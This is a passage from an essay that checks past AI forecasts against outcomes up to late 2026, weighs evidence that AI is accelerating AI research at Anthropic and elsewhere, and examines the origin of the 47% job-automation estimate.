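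A 35-year-old researcher who predicts that an advance in AI is thirty years away will be 65 before they can check the forecast, which leaves little time to improve with practice. Understanding what AI can do must help researchers somewhat in forecasting it, but it is no substitute for learning how far off their earlier long-range forecasts were.

Being close to the work can even make forecasts worse. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts found that forecasters generally performed poorly, and that those less attached to a single theory did better. Someone who has spent a career on one approach to AI will probably struggle to judge how far it can go.

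Forecasters can improve the conditions they work under by breaking the problem into parts, turning their reasoning into a simple model and predicting nearer milestones, so they soon learn whether they're right. Few did this before 2015. Better information alone doesn't seem to bring forecasters into agreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

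## How forecasts made since 2015 compare with what happened

Since 2015, survey teams have collected forecasts for many smaller milestones, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare predictions with results. Most groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, especially in mathematics. The size of the error depends heavily on the question, though, and some famous claims failed because they predicted more progress than occurred.

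### The AI Impacts milestones

In the 2016 ESPAI, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, and the combined forecast put 20 of them within ten years. The writer Scott Alexander checked these forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, along with those from the 2022 survey. The table's 2016 dates are the combined forecasts from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and its 2022 dates are the median answers Alexander used.

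| Task | 2016 date | 2022 date | When AI did it, by Alexander's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
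| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander found that six tasks had come earlier than the 2016 respondents expected and six were late, and concluded that the respondents had judged the pace about right. But he used median answers for 2016 too, which put school essays at 2023, while the published forecast was 2026. By the published dates, at least nine of the tasks he counted as done came early, and four were overdue. Translation probably arrived close to its forecast date, since the language models of 2024 could translate most popular languages about as well as a bilingual amateur.

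The overdue tasks are weak evidence that researchers were too optimistic. AI Impacts asks when a task will be feasible, and Grace and colleagues define that as when one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it wanted to. These labs have little reason to build a champion Angry Birds player, so that task may have been feasible for years.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than they expected and none later, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already achieved several, including the poker win, when AI Impacts asked. Within about three months of the survey, ChatGPT could do five more, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

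Alexander suspects that people pick a wait that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone with a fixed date in mind would have given the same year in both surveys, while someone who always says "about seven years" would have given a year six years later in the second. The forecast for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. The habit did little harm in 2016, when many of the tasks really were five to ten years away. Respondents were also bad at guessing the order in which tasks would be achieved, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected a task and how soon it happened.

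Most of the 2023 forecasts are still open. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, and could download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Leading models now finish software tasks that take a person about a week, so both have probably come early. (The 2016 date for truck driving, 2027, is a year away.)

### Professional forecasters in 2021 and 2022

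Experienced forecasters did no better on AI than the researchers had. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest with prize money on four AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57% and the best model got 68%. They were too optimistic about only one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded in a co-written forum post that language models had surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people in 2022 and 2023.

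Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could already see the jump in AI scores on the MATH benchmark, but they still underestimated how well AI would do. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to AI doing as well as it did.

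| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These levels are what AI achieved, not thresholds anyone chose in advance, so a well-calibrated forecaster would have given them about a 50% chance on average. Both groups' averages were far below that.

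For the Olympiad result, the Brier scores are:

- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955
- experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts' probability for the gold medal was almost four times the superforecasters', but their score was only about an eighth better. When an unlikely event happens, forecasts of 2% and 9% get similar Brier scores.

The four results aren't independent, because better language models explain all of them. If they were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that AI would do so well on all four.

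Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median did not clearly beat the rule that extends the trend.

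### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts for a single year were much more accurate. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
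| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

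The FrontierMath forecast was off by less than a percentage point, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, twelve times the previous record. People who answered before the announcement had a median below 24%, and those who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high, so the overall forecast of 40% fell between the two groups' errors.

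On Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies to keep quiet about good results, because a high hacking score would attract scrutiny. Others thought the benchmark was hard and didn't extend the trend.

The revenue forecast had the largest error. The questionnaire gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion assumes 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure explains less than half of the error, and the rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year rather than 3.4-fold.

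Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, for an average Brier score of 0.26, about what 50% forecasts would have scored. AI Digest had planned to void the question with the 30% forecast because OpenAI changed its rating system during the year. Leaving it out improves the average to 0.14, so with this few questions, whether the group looks skilled depends on whether that one is counted.

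About a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration, but on revenue only 58% did.

### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panelists made forecasts in 2025 and 2026 that events have already overtaken. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his October 2026 article compares its forecasts, including his own, with the results so far.

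| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
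| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. Yet the AI Digest respondents had expected 40% on FrontierMath a year sooner, and had made that forecast more than six months earlier. They were mostly junior people in AI who followed the subject closely, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, but at least on this question they did better than a panel chosen for expertise.

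Panelists in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey expected the time horizon to roughly double by the end of the year, but it did so before the survey closed.

Todd says superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were too optimistic. He blames his own low forecasts partly on how he read benchmark scores. When AI improves at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like one from 10% to 12%. It was also unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

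Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 is $225 billion, which may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Mathematics

The researchers' least accurate forecast was of when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected this in 2050. According to Todd, the median answer in December 2024 was about 2054, so the date moved slightly later, if anything, during a year of rapid progress.

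AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 21 months after that survey. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, could develop an infinite speed at some point within a finite time. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model showed that it can. According to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), around 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem together and had an answer about 88 hours after the first ones started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, at a cost Sam Altman put at roughly $10 million. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

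By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to the batch that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code long. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

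A median forecast of 2054 still leaves some chance of 2026. If the respondents thought the chance was the same every year, an even chance by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd's estimate was similar, at 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

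An older milestone is harder to score. In 2016, respondents gave 2059 as the year when AI would routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals. To meet the definition, AI must also come up with the theorems. AI solved famous problems in 2026, but people chose those problems, so on a strict reading the milestone might not have been met.

Many sceptics had said they would start to worry when AI achieved this. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most cautious colleagues in computer science would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems "will be the time to panic". He complains that people now dismiss it and name a new test. That response is partly reasonable, because computers can check proofs but not most other work. But people who chose the test in advance and still haven't changed their minds at all should explain why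 they chose it.

### "AI 2027" and the company leaders

Forecasters at the other extreme overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than their critics predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace of their scenario. For example, the scenario, published in April 2025, had a leading AI company worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication instead of two.

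The forecasts' accuracy varied by measure. The forecasters had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the forecasters' model, or 0.66 times the pace in a graph they had published by mistake.

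Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, so the choice of average matters about as much as the new data. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result for others to check.

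At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the later predictions, which depend on AI greatly speeding up its own development, will slip by the same proportion as the predictions tested so far, which were about products and benchmarks.

Company leaders look much worse if one counts missed deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger tracks famous predictions about AI, and by September 2026 only one of the five it had settled had come true, the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal. Besides Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human, these predictions failed:

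- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who was not speaking as a company head, said radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

Todd judges company leaders less harshly because he measures how late their predictions were. He suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Its method is fairer for someone who has to sign a contract or change a law by a certain date, while Todd's is better for judging whether a leader understands where the technology is going.

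Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. The ledger marks Altman's claim about agents as a miss, yet Lifland and Kokotajlo, judging much the same products, thought their own statement that AI would work more like employees in 2025 was "fairly accurate".

### Whether the choice of questions decides the result

Five settled predictions are too few to tell us much about how well company leaders forecast. Even if the five were a random sample of their predictions, one success in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. They aren't a random sample, because the ledger is meant to cover the most prominent predictions, and people remember bold claims better.

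The same method makes sceptics look just as bad. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the software engineer Dan Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a widely quoted critic of AI. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Someone who read only the ledger would conclude that AI is overhyped, the opposite of what they would conclude from reading only Luu.

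Relying on benchmarks can also bias an assessment of forecasts. Researchers usually build a benchmark while AI is still bad at it, and companies then work to raise their scores. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 settled questions from a contest that began in 2019. The forecasts showed no overall bias towards expecting too much or too little. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so a review of the benchmark questions alone would have found them clearly too cautious.

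Some of those other measures were poor, as Prieto says. For instance, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers mostly reflects machines that run scientific simulations. Many of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. Since then, forecasters have also underestimated revenue, which isn't a test that a company can train its model to pass, so it's hard to attribute the whole pattern to the choice of benchmarks.

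The participants in the 2022 tournament seem to have underestimated progress in AI in particular, since they were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group had forecast.

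Todd's comparison covers 18 months in which AI improved unusually fast, so almost any forecast based on progress in earlier years would have been too low. If progress slows in 2027, the people who did best in his comparison may rank last in the next one.

### From one year to several decades

The two attempts to test for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts found none. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. This difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and could easily be chance (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks was close to zero.

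Short-run skill may still be useful despite this, because people in the two camps can expect similar benchmark scores and disagree only about what the scores mean. Suppose someone who expects HLMI in 2030 had given a 55% chance that scores on FrontierMath would pass 40% in 2025, and someone who expects it in 2060 had given 45%. If they did, a reader who had trusted both forecasters equally should favour the first by only 55 to 45. The reader would need eleven such results, all independent and all favouring the same person, to become 90% sure which forecaster to trust. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so in practice it would take many more.

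Questions that forecasters disagree about are far more useful for deciding whom to believe. When LEAP's experts were asked whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, the top quarter gave a probability of at least 81% and the bottom quarter at most 30%. If AI does solve one by then, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally would become at least 73% confident in the top quarter over the bottom. That would be good evidence about whom to believe on mathematics, but weaker evidence on HLMI, which includes all the work that a computer can't check.

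Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%. Someone who trusted both groups equally should become 90% confident in the experts if he does, but only about 52% confident in the superforecasters if he doesn't.

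## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

People who expect superintelligence within a few years and people who expect it to take decades disagree above all about whether AI will speed up its own development. Anyone who extends a past trend assumes that research will continue at about the pace that produced it. If AI makes research faster, and faster research produces better AI, progress will outpace the trend and the predicted date will be too late. Researchers can already test whether AI is making research faster.

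### When the feedback loop grows and when it fades

The feedback loop works mainly through software. Better AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which make the AI better still. How long this can continue depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much computing power researchers need to test them. Computing power matters because a company can almost instantly copy an AI that does research, but not the chips that run the experiments.

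Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D computing power)^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. If labour doubles and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. If computing power doubles too, progress becomes twice as fast.

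Now suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software takes twice as much research as the one before. The loop grows if each doubling makes research more than twice as fast, and fades if the speedup is smaller. The inputs in this table are invented.

| Labour after each doubling | R&D computing power | Research speed | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | Unchanged | 1.83 times | 1.09 (fades) |
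| 5 times as much | Unchanged | 2.42 times | 0.83 (grows) |
| 3 times as much | Doubled | 2.50 times | 0.80 (grows) |

In the last row, the loop keeps going only because the company adds chips. To sustain it, the company would have to double its chips at ever shorter intervals, but chip factories and power stations take years to build.

When AI helps improve AI, progress is faster than it would be without AI, even if each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Evidence that AI is speeding up research is therefore not enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

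### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks working with the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, staffing figures, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

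The public part of the evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a second-hand summary, gives these results:

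| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case the acceleration is smaller than it looks, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

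METR tentatively guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". In September, before finishing the assessment, METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. So most of the speed-up so far probably comes from AI helping people rather than replacing them.

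Outsiders can debate the doubling using the public benchmark analysis, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic also redacted the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

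METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### How the AI Futures Project gets 1.7

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This is about what one gets by treating the causes as factors that multiply. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its factor is

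2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

and everything else supplies the remaining 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The result depends heavily on both of METR's judgments. Keeping the 80% but using METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4. Keeping the doubling but attributing only half of it to AI gives 1.4.

The project's forecasters had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was below 4%. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The new estimate puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

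A result this surprising could mean that the model was wrong, that the measurement is too high, or both. Someone who thought 1.7 very unlikely in August has some reason to favor a lower figure now, since METR's range extends well below 1.7.

### Why staff must speed up by more than 1.7

A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. One reason is that AI also improves because companies train it on more chips. Suppose half of past progress came from software and half from growth in training compute, which continues at its old rate. Software must then improve 2.4 times as fast to raise the overall pace to 1.7:

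0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, as Cotra assumes in a simple calculation, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or 2.4² ≈ 5.8. If software supplied two-thirds of past progress instead of half, the required gain in labour would be about 4.2.

Cotra does this calculation for a full doubling of progress and finds that it requires a labour gain of roughly 4 to 9. The requirement then rises because faster research uses up the easy ideas, so Cotra's final guess is about 10, though substantially more or less is plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12.

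A gain of 10 here means that each researcher gets through ten days of reading, thinking, coding and meetings in one day. A team of ten sharing the same work would get less done, because its members would spend much of their time coordinating. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

### Choosing the right experiments

AI could also get round a shortage of computing power by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight new, open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments in every attempt. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single chip.

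For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. They paid the experts to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts used the same coding agent but no other AI help. At least two people attempted each problem, and only the best attempt counted.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts' best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score, the model would typically need about 17. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, up from about every 14 months before.

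The models' final scores, however, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. AI is reaching good answers much sooner, which would help a company that is short of chips, but the best answers it can find are improving at about the same rate as before. That steady rate is a reason to doubt that AI will soon make discoveries well beyond what experts can make.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI's final submissions for originality. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient attempts. The experts didn't invent anything either. About 92% of their submissions followed or combined known methods, and the other 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to come up with something really new.

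When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four problems without telling the models the scoring method, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems the drop could be chance, and the comparison is harsh on Opus 5.0 because the experts had known the method. The drop is still a warning, because researchers at the frontier rarely have a clear score to aim for.

The AI Futures Project's model gives a 51% chance that better research taste alone could cause runaway progress. That would rise to 88% if real AI research followed the recent efficiency trend. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, which seems right given how tidy the problems they used are.

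### Trials with developers

TasteVal compares AI with people, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps people at work. METR tested this in a 2025 randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

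By February 2026, METR (2026) had data suggesting that newer tools do speed developers up. According to Lifland and colleagues, a second trial measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR (2026) said the data from that trial were unreliable, mainly because more developers had refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Developers who expected AI to save them the most time had the most reason to refuse, so the remaining volunteers were probably those whom AI helped least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't measure time properly when people ran several AI agents at once.

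METR has since tried a design that lets everyone use AI. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This compares one model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the comparison covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure, which is the kind of task AI does best.

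### Reasons for doubt

The largest reported gains come from people judging their own productivity, which the developers in the 2025 trial did badly. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The estimate of value is closer to what matters for research.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have further problems. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in the company's February risk report and found it weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". A later survey suggested a fourfold gain, but Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold speed-up in labour was very unlikely.

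Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably exaggerate how much AI speeds up coding, but point out that the staff's estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. A constant bias can't explain that rise. The bias could have grown, though, because it is harder to tell how much time AI saves when several agents are working at once.

Counting code avoids self-reports but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about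 concision, which may be wrong because AI can easily write long-winded code.

Some of the acceleration may have causes other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but attributed this to reasoning models, which people could have developed without much help from AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that does not cover the compute used for experiments.

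Suppose software progress has tripled in speed. In Greenblatt's formula, labour would have to increase more than sevenfold if R&D computing power stayed the same, but would only need to triple if the company also tripled that computing power. The speed-up in the second case would be just as real but harder to sustain, because the company would have to keep buying chips.

AI also still seems weak at deciding what to work on, which TasteVal didn't test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people and 50% for a coin flip. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models anticipated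 broad directions but were much worse at anticipating specific approaches.

Both tests count human choices as the right answer, so a model with better ideas than the experts would also lose marks. Still, an AI that can't match experts' judgment will need people to set its direction, and those people could become the bottleneck as the rest of the work gets faster.

### Measurements that would settle it

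The most useful missing number is how much computing power Anthropic has used for experiments in each quarter since 2024. If that use grew no faster than before, Tadepalli's objection fails and METR's 80% becomes much more believable. Anthropic could show the figures to a second independent team if it doesn't want to publish them. They may be hard to get, because midway through METR's assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

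Similar assessments of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether the doubling is specific to Anthropic or to its benchmarks. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on those benchmarks, so evaluators will need harder ones, including tasks that aren't scored automatically.

A company could also extend METR's pilot to real research. It might randomly give some teams its newest model and others one from six months earlier, with the same computing power for both. After two months, reviewers who don't know which team had which model would judge the results. Nobody would have to work without AI. The experiment would measure how much a better model improves the research that goes into the next one, which is the most important part of the loop.

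Finally, someone would need to repeat these measurements through 2027. If the feedback loop is growing, AI's contribution should keep rising even when spending on chips grows no faster than before. If the loop is fading, the contribution should level off while benchmark scores keep rising. METR's current range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to tell these cases apart, since a rise from 2 to 2.5 would fall within it.

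## Predictions of job automation and what happened to the jobs

Since 2013, researchers have named the jobs most at risk of automation. Governments count workers every month, so these predictions are much easier to check than forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. The main difficulty is that most of the predictions estimated what machines could do, but people who quoted them often took them as forecasts of unemployment.

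### Where the 47% came from

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, which is the most quoted figure in this debate. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, used O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation.

For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 of 702 occupations as automatable or not, choosing only occupations they felt sure about. They counted an occupation as automatable if "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all its tasks, given plenty of data. They labelled 37 of the 70 as automatable.

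To extend the labels to the other 632, they took nine ratings from the database for things that computers were bad at. Some covered dexterity and cramped workspaces, some covered originality and the fine arts, and the rest covered social skills such as persuasion and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model that relates these ratings to the 70 labels and gives every occupation a score, f. The probability that an occupation is automatable is then

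1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne called any occupation above 70% high risk. These occupations employed about 65 million workers, or 47% of employment. That total includes every worker in an occupation at 71% and none in one at 69%, so the 47% isn't the share of jobs they expected to disappear.

To test the model, the researchers repeatedly fitted it to half the labels and had it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the researchers labelled the jobs consistently, but not that the labels were correct. If they were wrong about what would be hard for computers, the model's predictions for hundreds of other occupations would contain the same mistake.

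Frey and Osborne gave no firm date, writing that these jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs companies would actually automate, and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and any new jobs. Other writers soon turned "perhaps a decade or two" into a deadline. Frey and Osborne had encouraged this a little by suggesting that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, but even on the strictest reading, the forecast period does not end until 2033.

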